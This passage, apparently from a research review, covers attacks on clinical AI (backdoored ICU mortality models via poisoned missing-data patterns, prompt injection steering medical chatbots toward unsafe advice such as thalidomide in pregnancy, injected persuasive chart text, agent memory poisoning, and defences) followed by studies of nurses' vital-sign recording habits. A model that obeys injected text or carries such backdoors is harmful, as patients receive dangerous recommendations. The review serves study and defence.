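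Joe and colleagues attacked four models that predicted death from 17 measurements over the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used another neural network to generate realistic patterns of missing measurements. For the simplest model, altering 0.4 percent of the training records was enough for the attack to succeed 98 percent of the time, whereas an earlier method that altered the values themselves needed 3 percent. The attack could make patients who died look like survivors, or the reverse. The researchers could also aim it mainly at patients who weighed more than 80 kg.

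Altering 2 percent of the records hardly changed the models' performance on normal data, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The false patterns were also about as similar to real patterns as real ones were to each other. The researchers concluded from this measured similarity that a person inspecting the data would be unlikely to notice the false patterns, but they did not test this with people.

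This attacker needs access to the training data and must later control which measurements appear in a particular patient's record over two days. The attack may also weaken if the developer leaves out the markers. *SoK* (2024), a review of security risks in healthcare AI, conjectures that backdoors may be harder to build into models of disease risk than into models that read heart traces, because disease-risk models take such varied inputs. Joe and colleagues' results suggest that varied inputs do not prevent backdoors. *BadCLM* (2024) describes a similar backdoor in language models that read clinical notes, triggered by a short piece of text.

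Even without a backdoor, skipping a measurement changes the markers as well as the values. A nurse can easily skip one but would have trouble predicting whether the score will rise or fall.

### Recent tests on sepsis and intensive-care models

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns systems related to sepsis alerts. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) studies, among other models, a mortality model built on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same database. The model's inputs include each vital sign's value and whether staff measured it during the stay.

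*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tests software that recommends treatment for patients who already have sepsis. The paper adds random noise to creatinine at every time step, leaves the circulatory measurements unchanged and records how far the recommendation moves. It assumes that a sound system should barely react, because creatinine is not critical to those treatment decisions. The same insensitivity would be a fault in a sepsis alert, because rising creatinine is a sign of organ dysfunction. Whether a change in output counts as a failure therefore depends on what the altered input means medically.

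Developers can also train a model to cope with variation. *CSRA* (2026) trains intensive-care sepsis predictors on both patients' original data and plausible variations of it. Performance improved consistently, and the method remained more effective when the models had only a short observation period. But the method does not search for the most damaging variations, so the results do not show that the models would withstand an attack.

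### Text that changes a language model's answer

Language models can take clinical notes and messages as input, so an attacker can use ordinary prose against them. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as an attack in which the attacker supplies text that the model treats as instructions instead of data. The attack is direct if the text is in the user's own request, and indirect if it is in a document or other source that the model reads. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* points out that the text can be invisible to human readers, or part of an image.

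The highest success rate comes from simulated consultations. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 216 dialogues between a patient and a chatbot and used prompt injection in half of them. A program added text to the patient's message before it reached the model, as malicious software in a web browser could. Some of the added text made an unsuitable treatment seem to fit the patient's situation, and some cited invented studies or guidelines.

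Three small commercial models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues, compared with 4 of the 108 without an injection. Two turns later, the unsafe advice was still present in 75 of the injected dialogues. The researchers also used a refined attack to try to get three leading models of October 2025 to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. It succeeded in all five runs with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five runs of one scenario are too few to rank the models, and companies have since released newer ones.

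Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, came closer to tampering with a chart. They took 591 exam questions that describe a patient and ended each description with an added passage that argued for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage they tried, two gave the model instructions and six used persuasion. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had originally answered correctly and then switched to that wrong answer.

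The researchers tested two models, Qwen and Llama, alone and in systems where several copies of a model play clinicians discussing a case. MDAgents assigns each case to one clinician or a team, depending on its complexity. In MedAgents, a group of specialists talks until they agree. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with no defence, with PromptArmor (an existing tool that looks for injected text), and with the researchers' own defence.

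| System | No defence | PromptArmor | Sakib and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 28.7 | 14.3 | 4.1 |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8 | 15.0 | 3.7 |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama alone | 52.2 | 17.7 | 5.6 |
| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9 | 23.9 | 7.4 |

Discussion among the agents gave little reliable protection because every agent read the same altered record. Existing defences worked best against passages that gave instructions. A note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists contained no instruction to detect. Even with the existing defence that worked best against it, this note changed 31 percent of MDAgents' answers when the system ran on Qwen and 44 percent when it ran on Llama.

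When Sakib and colleagues prompted a misled model to compare the injected passage with the patient's findings, it rejected the passage in 84 to 89 percent of cases. Their defence builds on this result by separating findings, such as symptoms and test results, from opinions, such as diagnoses and recommendations, and removing opinions that the findings do not support. The defence worked less well on free-text advice, where it reduced the share of harmful answers from 27–33 percent to 12–20 percent.

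If a clinician writes that sepsis is unlikely, the defence checks that claim against the recorded vital signs, so it relies on those records being true. If a nurse has typed a breathing rate of 20 for a patient breathing at 22, the defence uses the false figure in its check.

The persuasive passages also look much like normal charting. A doctor may sincerely write that a fast heart rate is due to pain, and colleagues may copy the sentence into later notes. If the doctor is wrong, a language model that reads those notes could make the same error even without an attack.

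Sakib and colleagues started with the text already in the record and did not study how it would get there. Attacks may succeed less often if the system first has to retrieve the text. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that in medical tasks, direct injections generally worked better than text planted in retrieved notes or in the output of other software. In *MPIB* (2026), a set of 9,697 medical test cases, a larger share of the failures were moderate instead of severe when the injection came through a retrieved document.

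*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested an attack that plants false entries in the stored memory of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. With just six genuine entries in memory, the attack succeeded at best 38 percent of the time with one model and 27 or 28 percent with another. When the agent retrieved only three entries at a time, the rates were 6 percent and zero. According to the paper, real health systems, with millions of records, should be much harder to attack in this way. Outside medicine, *INFUSE* (2026) reports that indirect injections compromised about 20 percent of runs on average. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but Lee and colleagues' 94 percent is clearly not a general rate for text planted somewhere in a patient's record.

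### From the program to the ward

A nurse can alter far fewer values than these programs can. Sun and colleagues' attack typically changed about 27 cells, most of them probably laboratory values, which nurses do not type in. Sun and colleagues also found that an attack that changes fewer cells has to change each one more. A nurse can change only one or two readings, so each would have to move further from the truth, which makes the change easier to notice.

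The nurse also gets less feedback than SurvAttack, which needs the predicted time after every trial change and takes about 66 trials on an average record just to test removing each code. She usually sees only whether an alert fires. She cannot restore the chart and try again, and by the next reading the patient's condition may have changed. Over many shifts she might learn which entries tend to matter, especially if the software displays the risk score, but that would not let her compute the best change for one patient.

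An intruder or insider who can alter data on its way to the model could do more than someone charting at the bedside. They could change laboratory results as well as vital signs and, with a copy of the model, search for changes that make it fail. The experiments are therefore better evidence about this kind of attack than about bedside charting. Their success rates show what is possible once someone is attacking, but don't estimate how often attacks happen in hospitals.

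Sun and colleagues point out that when a patient's score is already close to the cut-off, a small change to the record is enough to flip the model's prediction. A nurse is therefore most likely to affect a learned alert in these cases.

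## Statistical traces in recorded vital signs

Strategic recording of vital signs should leave an excess of values just inside a threshold, and researchers have found this excess in some vital signs. Nurses have the most control over recorded breathing rates, but counting shortcuts and habit could explain most of the excess there. Most of the thresholds studied belong to early warning scores and escalation charts, which tell ward staff when to call for help. No study tested a machine-learning sepsis alert, though such alerts use the same measurements.

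Digit preference and boundary effects are easy to confuse. Digit preference means recording round, even or habitual numbers more often than they occur. A boundary effect is an excess of recorded values just short of the threshold at which staff must act. The two coincide at 20 breaths a minute, because 20 is an even, round number and, on many charts, the highest rate that counts as normal.

### Measuring the excess

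Economists call the second pattern bunching, and look for it in data such as incomes reported just below a tax bracket. The analyst draws a histogram of the recorded values and fits a smooth curve to it, leaving out the points near the threshold so that a spike there doesn't distort the curve. The curve estimates how many readings would fall at those points if the threshold had no influence. The excess is the recorded count minus this estimate.

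Staff favour certain digits across the whole range of a vital sign, so the analyst must also correct for that preference. In the invented example below, nurses must call a doctor if the breathing rate is above 20, and the analyst fits the curve without the counts at 20, 21 and 22. At the other rates, staff record even numbers 30 percent more often than the curve predicts and odd numbers 30 percent less often. The analyst therefore raises every expected count for an even number by 30 percent and lowers every expected count for an odd number by 30 percent, including those at 20, 21 and 22.

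| Breathing rate | Smooth curve | Adjusted for even-number habit | Recorded | Recorded minus adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 0 |
| 19 | 900 | 630 | 630 | 0 |
| 20 | 800 | 1,040 | 1,240 | +200 |
| 21 | 700 | 490 | 390 | −100 |
| 22 | 600 | 780 | 680 | −100 |
| 23 | 500 | 350 | 350 | 0 |
| 24 | 400 | 520 | 520 | 0 |

There are 440 more readings of 20 than the smooth curve alone predicts. Habit accounts for 240 of them. The other 200 match the number missing from 21 and 22, as would happen if staff had recorded those readings as 20, below the threshold.

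Kleinig, To and colleagues applied this method to 2,724,782 measurements taken over two years, during 15,734 stays on general and acute medical wards at a hospital in Adelaide (*Vital sign measurements demonstrate terminal digit bias and boundary effects*, *Emergency Medicine Australasia*, 2024). They fitted a flexible curve with separate terms for multiples of 2, 5 and 10, and tested for an excess of readings at the boundaries on the hospital's escalation chart.

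| Vital sign | Boundary values recorded too often | Excess of even numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 60 and 99 | 26.1% |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | None found |
| Systolic blood pressure | 100 | 18.8% |
| Breathing rate | None, including at 20 | 93.5% |

All four boundary values are at the edge of the chart's normal range. The heart rate of 99 is the hardest to explain by digit preference, because it is neither even nor a multiple of five. Adjusting for digit preference also ruled out some apparent anomalies. Systolic pressures of 170, for example, looked too common in the histogram, but a general preference for even numbers and multiples of five accounted for the excess.

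Kleinig and colleagues report the statistical significance of the boundary effects but not their size. With more than half a million readings of each vital sign, even a slight excess could be significant. Treatment may also cause some of the effect. If a nurse turns up a patient's oxygen until the saturation reaches the 95 percent boundary and then records 95, the entry is accurate.

Oddly, the boundary effects appeared in the three signs that machines usually measure but not in breathing rate, which staff count themselves. One possible reason is that a machine's display often fluctuates, which lets a nurse choose among true readings. The histogram, as well as the fitted curve, supports the finding of no boundary effect in breathing rate. It was roughly symmetrical around 18, with about as many readings at 19, 20 and 21 as at 17, 16 and 15, so 20 had no surplus compared with 16.

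### Twenty breaths a minute

Data from Nottingham seem to contradict this. Fogarty, West and colleagues (2023), in *Error in respiratory rate measurement by direct observation*, examined 843,006 breathing rates from 9,624 patients with suspected or confirmed Covid-19. NEWS2, the British early warning score, gives no points for a rate of 20 and two points for 21. Staff recorded 20 on 125,149 occasions, compared with 98,406 expected from a bell curve, and 21 on only 10,312 occasions, compared with 32,395 expected.

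The surplus at 20 and the shortage at 21 are similar in size, as if staff had recorded some readings of 21 as 20. But the number of readings rose again at 22, which scores the same two points as 21, and a nurse avoiding the points would have avoided 22 as well. Fogarty and colleagues attribute the general surplus of even numbers to staff counting breaths for half a minute and doubling the result, but their curve does not adjust for this.

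The curve predicts three readings of 20 for each reading of 21, but the record contains twelve. Staff in Adelaide recorded even numbers nearly twice as often as odd ones. By a rough calculation, the same preference in Nottingham would raise the expected ratio to about six to one. The remaining factor of two could come from staff avoiding the threshold, a stronger preference for even numbers in Nottingham, or a curve that fits badly.

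*Comparison of manual and automated respiratory rate measurements on hospital wards* (Gonem, Stones and colleagues, 2025), a later study in the same city, compared nurses' counts with readings from a wearable sensor. Each of the 31 patients, on three respiratory wards, wore an adhesive patch that senses movement of the chest and abdomen. The study paired 1,121 of the nurses' readings with sensor readings taken within 15 minutes. Of the nurses' readings, 22.7 percent were 20 breaths per minute and only 3.4 percent were 21. The sensor's readings formed a smooth curve that peaked at 24, so the spike at 20 is very unlikely to have come from the patients' breathing.

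However, the sensor does not reveal the true rate. On average it read 2.5 breaths a minute higher than the nurses' counts, and individual readings typically fell between 7.9 below and 12.9 above the nurse's count. When the rate changed noticeably from one reading to the next, nurse and sensor agreed on the direction only 56 percent of the time. The sensor may read too high, the nurses may count too low, or the patients may have moved around just before or after the nurse's count. PMD Solutions, which makes the device, is among the authors' affiliations, but the paper concludes that agreement with manual counts was not clinically acceptable and that the system probably needs more development.

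Gonem and colleagues note that nurses may have estimated many of the respiratory rates, or counted breaths for 15 seconds and multiplied by four. Counting this way gives only multiples of four, and the nurses' readings peaked at 20 and 24. But these are also the last values before NEWS2 adds points, at 21 and again at 25, so the cause is unclear from the peaks alone. A third peak at 16, where the score has no boundary, would have favoured the counting explanation, but three quarters of the nurses' readings were between 18 and 24.

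Habit can produce spikes with no boundary nearby. In *Is everyone really breathing 20 times a minute*, Badawy, Nguyen and Clark (2017) analysed 36,966 stays at six American hospitals. The highest recorded breathing rate was 18 or 20 on 75 percent of hospital days, and the highest and lowest rates were the same on 26 percent. Heart rates, which machines measured, roughly followed a bell curve. Even on the day before patients went to intensive care with respiratory failure, their recorded breathing rates varied no more than those of other patients on the day of admission. Badawy and colleagues concluded that staff often made a "spot" estimate and wrote 18 or 20 to mean "normal". The pattern was almost the same in public and other hospitals, so they doubted that a lack of resources was the only reason.

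For *Improving Respiratory Rate Accuracy in the Hospital*, Keshvani, Berger and colleagues (2019) observed care assistants taking vital signs on a 28-bed ward and found that many did not count breaths. The assistants recorded a median rate of 18 breaths per minute, while trained observers who counted the same patients' breaths within half an hour got a median of 12. The assistants did not know how the rate affected patients' care, so they were unlikely to be choosing it to influence an alert.

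The researchers attached five-dollar stopwatches to the equipment carts and taught the assistants to count breaths while the blood pressure cuff inflated and deflated. The assistants' median recorded rate fell to 14, matching the trained observers' median in the second round of checks, and the share of readings within two breaths of the observers' count rose from 36 to 58 percent. The distribution of recorded rates changed little on two comparison wards. The intervention was associated with a fall of 7.8 percentage points in the share of stays in which a patient met exactly two SIRS criteria, one of them fast breathing. Since many sepsis alerts use SIRS, the old recording habit had probably been causing false alarms. Careless recording here made patients look sicker, whereas someone trying to silence an alert would want them to look healthier.

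Careful counting also leaves much uncertainty, because breathing is irregular. Drummond, Fischer and Arvind (2020), in *Current clinical methods of measurement of respiratory rate give imprecise values*, recorded every breath of 25 acutely ill patients for at least half an hour. A computer then took random 30-second samples, as if a nurse had counted the same patient many times. On average, the middle half of a patient's counts spanned 3.4 breaths a minute. Among patients whose overall rate was between 19 and 25, a 30-second count gave the correct number of early-warning points only 47 percent of the time. Counting for two minutes raised this to just 54 percent.

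Random variation of this kind spreads readings out, so it cannot explain the spike at 20. But it does make selective recording possible. If nurses recount only after a high result and keep the lower figure, entries will accumulate below the threshold even though every one is a real count.

### An excess of 36.0 °C

The largest of these studies, *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* (Jackson, Woods and colleagues, 2023), analysed 4,375,654 complete sets of vital signs from four hospitals in Oxford. The most striking anomaly was in temperature, where exactly 36.0 °C accounted for 15.0 percent of all readings, although the fitted curve suggested a true share of about 4 percent.

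The researchers estimated how many of these readings were wrong by assuming that staff replaced a fraction p of all temperatures with 36.0 and recorded the rest correctly. If t is the share of temperatures that were truly 36.0, the recorded share should be p + (1 − p) × t. The best estimate of p was 11.3 percent. With t at 4 percent, the formula gives 0.113 + 0.887 × 0.04, or about 15 percent, which matches the recorded share.

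Ordinary rounding is unlikely to explain the frequent entries of 36.0, since the same staff rounded only about 2 percent of heart rates and blood pressures to the nearest ten. The thermometer was separate from the machine that measured those signs, and staff typed every result into a tablet that could not check whether they had taken the measurement. Jackson and colleagues therefore suspect that staff often entered 36.0 without taking a temperature, perhaps because the thermometer was missing or the patient looked well.

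The circumstances fit this explanation. Readings of 36.0 were most common between six and eight in the morning, when most patients have their first routine check of the day. They made up 16.0 percent of temperatures after a normal previous reading but only 5.7 percent after an abnormal one. Some gap is expected because a fever takes time to settle, but the researchers thought this one was too large for that to be the whole reason. The share also ranged from 11 to 22 percent across the hospitals and fell over the three and a half years of the study.

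Entering 36.0 would be a poor way to avoid NEWS2 points, because it scores one point, whereas anything from 36.1 to 38.0 scores none. Under SIRS, a low temperature counts only if it is below 36, so 36.0 is just inside the normal range. The same invented reading can therefore help trigger a NEWS2 alert and prevent a SIRS one. If a patient's true temperature is 38.6 and someone enters 36.0 without measuring it, a SIRS-based alert loses a criterion, whatever the reason for the entry. Jackson and colleagues assume in their model that every true temperature is equally likely to be replaced, but staff probably take more care with a patient who seems feverish, so the 11.3 percent is not an estimate of how many fevers the hospitals missed.

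### Whether staff pull readings towards normal

Bunching tests cover a few values near a threshold. Anaesthesia researchers have asked more broadly whether staff "smooth" the record by writing down less extreme numbers than the monitor shows. Several earlier studies reported that they do, but Tomlinson, Pimentel and colleagues gave reasons to doubt them in *Smoothing Effect in Vital Sign Recordings* (2018). A monitor that records constantly catches brief peaks that a nurse checking every few hours does not see. It also records false values, for instance when a sensor slips, and a nurse who leaves these out makes the record more accurate.

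Tomlinson and colleagues compared manual chart entries with monitor readings from 271 patients on a surgical ward in Oxford, using 3,740 pairs of breathing rates and similar numbers of heart rates and oxygen saturations. They paired each manual entry with the monitor's median over the surrounding five minutes, which removes brief peaks and most false values. If staff smooth the record, the gap between the monitor and the chart should widen as readings become more abnormal.

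They found no clear sign of this in heart rate or breathing rate. For oxygen saturation, the gap widened only slightly. At a saturation of 91 percent, the nurses' figure averaged 0.88 percentage points higher than the monitor's, which is within the measurement error of most oximeters.

This is good evidence against a strong, general bias on that ward, but it does not rule out bunching. If a few nurses recorded 21 as 20, the overall trend would hardly change. False entries were also unlikely on this ward because the patients were on bedside monitors, and staff probably copied heart rate and oxygen saturation straight from the screen. If someone had written down a much lower heart rate, the monitor would still have shown the true one.

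### When the nurse's number predicts better

A recorded number that differs from the measurement may still contain useful information. *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) found signs of this in 16,795 sets of observations from 200 surgical patients. Ward nurses converted each vital sign into points and added them up by hand. When the researchers repeated the calculation, they found 1,554 sets that should have triggered an alert. In 515 of these (33.1 percent), the nurses had not recorded a score high enough to do so.

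Many of the mistakes came just as a patient's condition was changing. Nurses mis-scored 3.0 percent of complete sets during a run of zero scores, but 55.3 percent of the first sets after such a run. They may have expected another zero. The vital signs were still on the chart and only the score was wrong, so software that adds up the points would prevent these errors.

After a missed alert, 73.2 percent of the next sets of vital signs correctly scored below the alert threshold, compared with 45.8 percent after a correctly scored alert. Clifton and colleagues inferred that nurses could sense improvement before the score reflected it. But the comparison does not account for how far above the threshold each patient was. Nurses may make more mistakes when a score barely reaches the threshold, and these patients are also more likely to be below it at the next check.

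Churpek, Snyder and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy Comparisons between Manual and Automated Respiratory Rate for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, tested the value of staff's measurements more directly. On a cancer ward in Chicago, they paired 1,402 manual breathing rates with readings from a wearable device and compared how well each predicted a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. When a reading taken before such a transfer was compared with one that was not, the pre-transfer reading was higher about 67 percent of the time for manual rates and 60 percent for automated rates. The manual rates' advantage was at values above 18 breaths per minute.

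Churpek and colleagues suggest that staff may record a standard respiratory rate such as 18 for patients who look well, and count breaths properly only when they are worried. A high recorded rate would then reflect both fast breathing and a nurse's concern. This resembles Levanon and Rosenfeld's case of aligned incentives, in which people's private opinions make a system more accurate. Another possibility is that the device picked up brief rises caused by movement or emotion, which are poor indicators of how ill a patient is.

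The evidence for either explanation is thin. The pairs came from only 51 admissions, five of which involved a transfer to intensive care. The analysis treated repeated readings from one patient as independent, so the difference is less certain than it suggests. Philips, which made the device, funded the study but had no role in the analysis, and the result did not favour its product. Gonem and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kellett and others with the opposite result, in which automated breathing rates, but not manual ones, predicted death in hospital.

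If Churpek and colleagues are right, a hospital that replaces manual breath counts with a sensor could make its sepsis alert less accurate, even though the sensor records breathing rates more accurately. They propose recording staff's concern separately, so that it no longer has to be conveyed through a vital sign.

### Telling avoidance from habit

None of these studies can show why staff recorded the numbers they did. Kleinig and colleagues give several possible explanations for the boundary effects in Adelaide. Staff may have learned that an abnormal value brings extra work, or they may have judged that a patient was well and the cut-off was in the wrong place, perhaps without being aware of doing either. A histogram looks the same in all these cases. It also combines entries by many people, some of whom may be avoiding a threshold while others are rounding.

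Better data could narrow the possibilities. The table sets out what habit and avoidance would each predict.

| Test | If habit causes the excess | If staff are avoiding the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital moves the threshold | The excess stays at the old value | The excess moves to the new one |
| The hospital saves device readings beside typed values | Typed values differ in both directions, at all levels | Most changes are near the threshold, towards the side that needs no action |
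| Researchers compare busy and quiet shifts | All rounding increases on busy shifts | The excess at the threshold grows more than rounding elsewhere |

A change of threshold is probably the most informative test, because patients' breathing and nurses' counting methods should stay the same when the rule changes. Researchers would still need comparison wards where the rule did not change, as in Keshvani and colleagues' study, in case recording was already improving. They could also compare hospitals with different thresholds. If the cut-off causes the excess at a heart rate of 99 in Adelaide, that excess should not appear in a hospital whose only cut-off is the SIRS value of 90.

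Saved device readings would help most with checking heart rate and oxygen saturation. If a nurse typed a heart rate of 99, the saved readings would show whether the monitor had displayed 99 at about that time or had stayed at 108 or above, in which case the entry was false or mistaken. This check would often fail for breathing rate, because sensors and nurses can disagree by seven or more breaths per minute, so a sensor could not settle whether a recorded 20 should have been 22.

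Staffing data are harder to interpret because a busy nurse has more reason to avoid an alert but is also more likely to estimate a breathing rate. Both behaviours may therefore increase when staff are busy. Knowing who made each entry would help to separate them. Keshvani and colleagues compared 11 care assistants and found that most recorded a wider range of rates after the training, while three kept to a narrow range that shifted down by a few breaths. Jackson and colleagues had no staff identities, so they could not tell whether the readings of 36.0 came from a few people or from nearly everyone.

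Even if an excess moved with the threshold, researchers could not tell from it whether nurses had falsified their counts or recounted until they got a lower one. They would have to watch the nurses at work or ask them.

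## What nurses and doctors say they do

Researchers have observed and interviewed ward staff, but mostly in studies of early warning scores rather than sepsis alerts. No known study quotes a nurse or doctor who admits changing a reading to trigger or silence a sepsis alert. Staff describe skipping observations, recording breathing rates that nobody counted, and entering readings long after taking them. Whatever the reason, a sepsis alert that uses the same vital signs would then have missing, false or late data.

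### A red clock and no place for a reason

For *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management* (2019), Hope, Griffiths and colleagues interviewed 17 ward staff at a hospital in the south of England. Staff entered vital signs on a handheld device, which calculated an early warning score and set the time until the next check, from 30 minutes for the highest scores to 12 hours for the lowest. A clock on the screen turned amber when a check was due and red when it was overdue by 30 percent of the interval. Only a full set of vital signs stopped the clock, so a nurse who took just a pulse and an oxygen reading had still missed the check.

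At first, staff treated the device's schedule as advice. Six interviewees said that staff let people with dementia sleep through scheduled checks, because waking them could make them aggressive or disturb the rest of the ward. Patients with chronic lung disease often score points for oxygen and breathing even when they are no worse than usual, so the device could require hourly checks on them. One nurse said that staff always got a doctor to write in the notes that such a patient did not need them. Colleagues agreed on these omissions openly, and the device showed the checks as late or missed.

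The hospital then began to judge wards on the device's data, and managers compared wards with one another. Staff had to complete 80 percent of checks within 133 percent of the scheduled interval, so an hourly check became late after 80 minutes. The software had no field for explaining a missed check, so a nurse who missed one because another patient had collapsed hurt the ward's figures as much as a nurse who forgot. One interviewee found it demoralising to expect a bad report after a shift spent "preserving life".

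A nurse who thought a check unnecessary could now wake the patient anyway, accept the red clock or hide the omission. According to one interviewee, some staff hid it by selecting a setting on the device that stopped the red clock. This strategic input was riskier than the old practice. From a red clock, the next nurse could at least see that nobody had checked the patient, and could read the reason in a doctor's note.

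Nurses' reasons can be sincere and still wrong. Interviewees acknowledged that scheduled checks sometimes revealed deterioration in patients they had thought stable, and ten of the 17 saw some benefit in the targets. A field for logging these reasons, which Hope and colleagues recommend, would also have let other staff question them.

Even if staff record their checks honestly, a ward could meet the target and leave some patients unwatched. Suppose 20 patients are due the same number of checks overnight, and staff skip every check on the four with dementia but do all the others on time. The ward scores 80 percent, but a sepsis alert would have no new vital signs for those four patients until morning. Hope and colleagues warn that permitted margins can hide this kind of systematic neglect.

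### Breathing rates that nobody counted

Some Australian emergency nurses have described recording a breathing rate they had not checked. Flenady, Dwyer and Applegarth (2017), in *Explaining transgression in respiratory rate observation methods in the emergency department*, analysed interviews and written answers from 79 registered nurses. The nurses did not believe that every patient needed an accurate breathing rate at every round of observations, but their hospitals often required a value each time.

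In a companion article in *Grounded Theory Review*, Flenady, Dwyer and Applegarth explain why the nurses did not leave the breathing rate blank. A missing rate makes the early warning score wrong, and an incomplete chart can look like negligence, so nurses often wrote down a normal rate without counting.

Some nurses said the time spent counting breaths would do more good elsewhere. One said that in a department full of buzzers and waiting ambulances, a minute of counting felt like "standing still apparently doing nothing". Others thought the diagnosis made a count pointless. A nurse looking after someone with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, would not stop to count breaths for a patient with a migraine. Another said that a sore big toe did not call for a respiratory assessment. Skipping the count made nurses uneasy to varying degrees because it conflicted with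 their professional standards. Flenady and colleagues interpret these justifications as ways of reducing that unease.

These are the clearest admissions of false vital signs in the interview research. The nurses chose the numbers to satisfy a rule that the chart must be complete. Nothing suggests that they were trying to keep an alert from firing. A simple rule-based alert would treat an invented respiratory rate of 18 like an empty box. A colleague who sees an empty box can go and count the patient's breaths, but an invented 18 looks like a measurement. It also hides the missing measurement from any learned model that uses missing values as information.

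The nurses skipped the count mainly for patients who seemed to be breathing normally, much as strategic classification predicts that staff will alter inputs for patients who look well. But a patient with a sore toe may have an infection, which can lead to sepsis. Flenady told HealthTimes about a patient whose charts showed a normal breathing rate all night, when the rate should have revealed a decline. Staff had recorded it by hand, and she could not find out whether anyone had counted.

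In *The accuracy of respiratory rate assessment by doctors* (Philip, Pack and colleagues, 2014), about half of 54 doctors at a London hospital said that they normally estimated breathing rates by eye. The doctors watched three videos of a person breathing at 30, 6 and 72 breaths a minute, all far outside the normal range. After watching for 12 seconds without a timer, only 48 percent gave an abnormal figure for all three. When they watched again and counted against a clock, 81 percent did. At 30 breaths a minute, the quick estimates were nearly right on average but had a standard deviation of about 10, so a glance could easily put a fast-breathing patient below a threshold of 20. The study did not test nurses, who take most of the readings on wards.

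None of the doctors thought recorded breathing rates were always accurate, and 72 percent thought they were only sometimes accurate. *How registered nurses are measuring respiratory rates*, a review of 19 studies, found that nurses often estimated the rate or used incorrect technique. Ansell, Meyer and Thompson (2014), in *Why don't nurses consistently take patient respiratory rates?*, attributed inaccurate recording to nurses having more urgent work.

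### The cost of calling for help

Nurses are often required to call someone when a patient's score is abnormal. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 qualitative studies from seven countries to find out why staff sometimes don't. Of the 599 participants, 218 were in a single Australian study.

Staff in eight of the studies described hostile responses, or no response, from rapid response teams, which wards can summon to a deteriorating patient. Seven studies reported fear of a reprimand or of looking stupid. Ward doctors sometimes resented a nurse who bypassed them. Staff shortages also contributed, and some staff trusted their own judgement more than the score. The earlier worked example, in which avoiding an alert saves a nurse 10 minutes, leaves out most of these pressures. A junior nurse who expects a humiliating phone call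 may worry more about the call than about the time.

Eight studies described trouble with patients whose usual values lie outside the thresholds. Someone with chronic lung disease can trigger the system repeatedly without getting any worse, and staff may start to ignore the score. At one American hospital, nurses could record that an abnormal value was normal for the patient, but the system still required them to notify a physician. Hospitals can adjust the thresholds for an individual, though staff at an Irish hospital said this rarely happened. O'Neill and colleagues warn that adjusting the thresholds can effectively remove a patient from the warning system, and that staff rarely review the new settings.

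Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019), in *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, saw similar behaviour during 55 hours of observation on 12 wards of an English hospital trust. Some nurses justified not acting on an abnormal score by saying it was usual for the patient. Staff also did not always call again if the readings stayed equally abnormal. They may often be right, but a patient with chronic lung disease can also develop sepsis, and by then the staff may have learned to disregard the warning.

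Ignoring a score does not change the data behind it, and O'Neill and colleagues did not identify falsified readings as a theme. Their synthesis is therefore evidence only of motive. It also describes an opposing motive, as staff in four studies called for help partly to protect themselves from blame. In *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* (Langkjaer, Bove and colleagues, 2021), a focus group study of 45 Danish nurses, one participant similarly thought that nurses documented "to cover our backs". A nurse who dreads the call and also fears blame has a reason to prefer a normal reading, because a high score with no recorded call could count against her later. This is an inference from the two motives, and the nurses did not say that they acted on it.

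Staff can also want a higher score. In nine of the studies that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed, the warning system gave staff licence to seek help across professional boundaries. Danish nurses told Langkjaer and colleagues that doctors sometimes took their worries less seriously when the patient's score was low. One described phoning a doctor about an unstable patient and being asked for the score, which might be only 2. Such a nurse could get more attention by recording a faster breathing rate, but the researchers do not report anyone doing so. Some participants had a legitimate alternative because their version of the score let nurses openly lower it by up to 4 points or raise it by up to 6.

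### False times for the patient's benefit

In Norwegian home care, a researcher saw nurses make false entries to help patients. *Gaming the system to care for patients* (Strandås, Wackerhausen and Bondas, 2019) draws on 135 hours with ten nurses in two municipalities and on interviews with the nurses and eight patients. The municipalities allotted each patient a number of minutes for specified tasks. Nurses started a timer on their phones at each visit, and their managers could follow the results.

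If visits took less time than planned, the municipality might cut the patient's allotment. Many nurses therefore started the timer before they entered the house, let it run after they left, or changed it afterwards to show the planned time. Some also overstated how much time a patient needed, or obtained one service under the name of another. They used the spare minutes for conversation, emergencies and patients who needed more help that day.

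The nurses said their loyalty was to patients, and one called herself a "little rebel". They also had other motives, because the home-care service lost funding when a patient's time shrank, and the false times left room in a crowded schedule. Some nurses told their managers openly that they departed from the plan, and the managers mostly accepted their reasons. Others did so secretly and documented the visit as if they had followed the plan.

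No alert depended on these timers, and a false visit length is very different from a false breathing rate. But the study shows that nurses who think a rule is bad for patients may falsify the data it uses, and may consider this good care. It also shows how the false data can protect the rule from criticism, because if every visit appears to take the planned time, the municipality has no evidence that its plans are wrong.

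### Who agrees to talk

The people in these studies volunteered. Hope and colleagues wanted to recruit from the wards with the best and worst records of night-time checks, but too few staff volunteered, so they opened the study to everyone eligible. Of the 17 people they interviewed, six worked on wards in the top quarter for compliance and three on wards in the bottom quarter. Staff with a grievance against the targets had more reason to volunteer than staff with something serious to hide.

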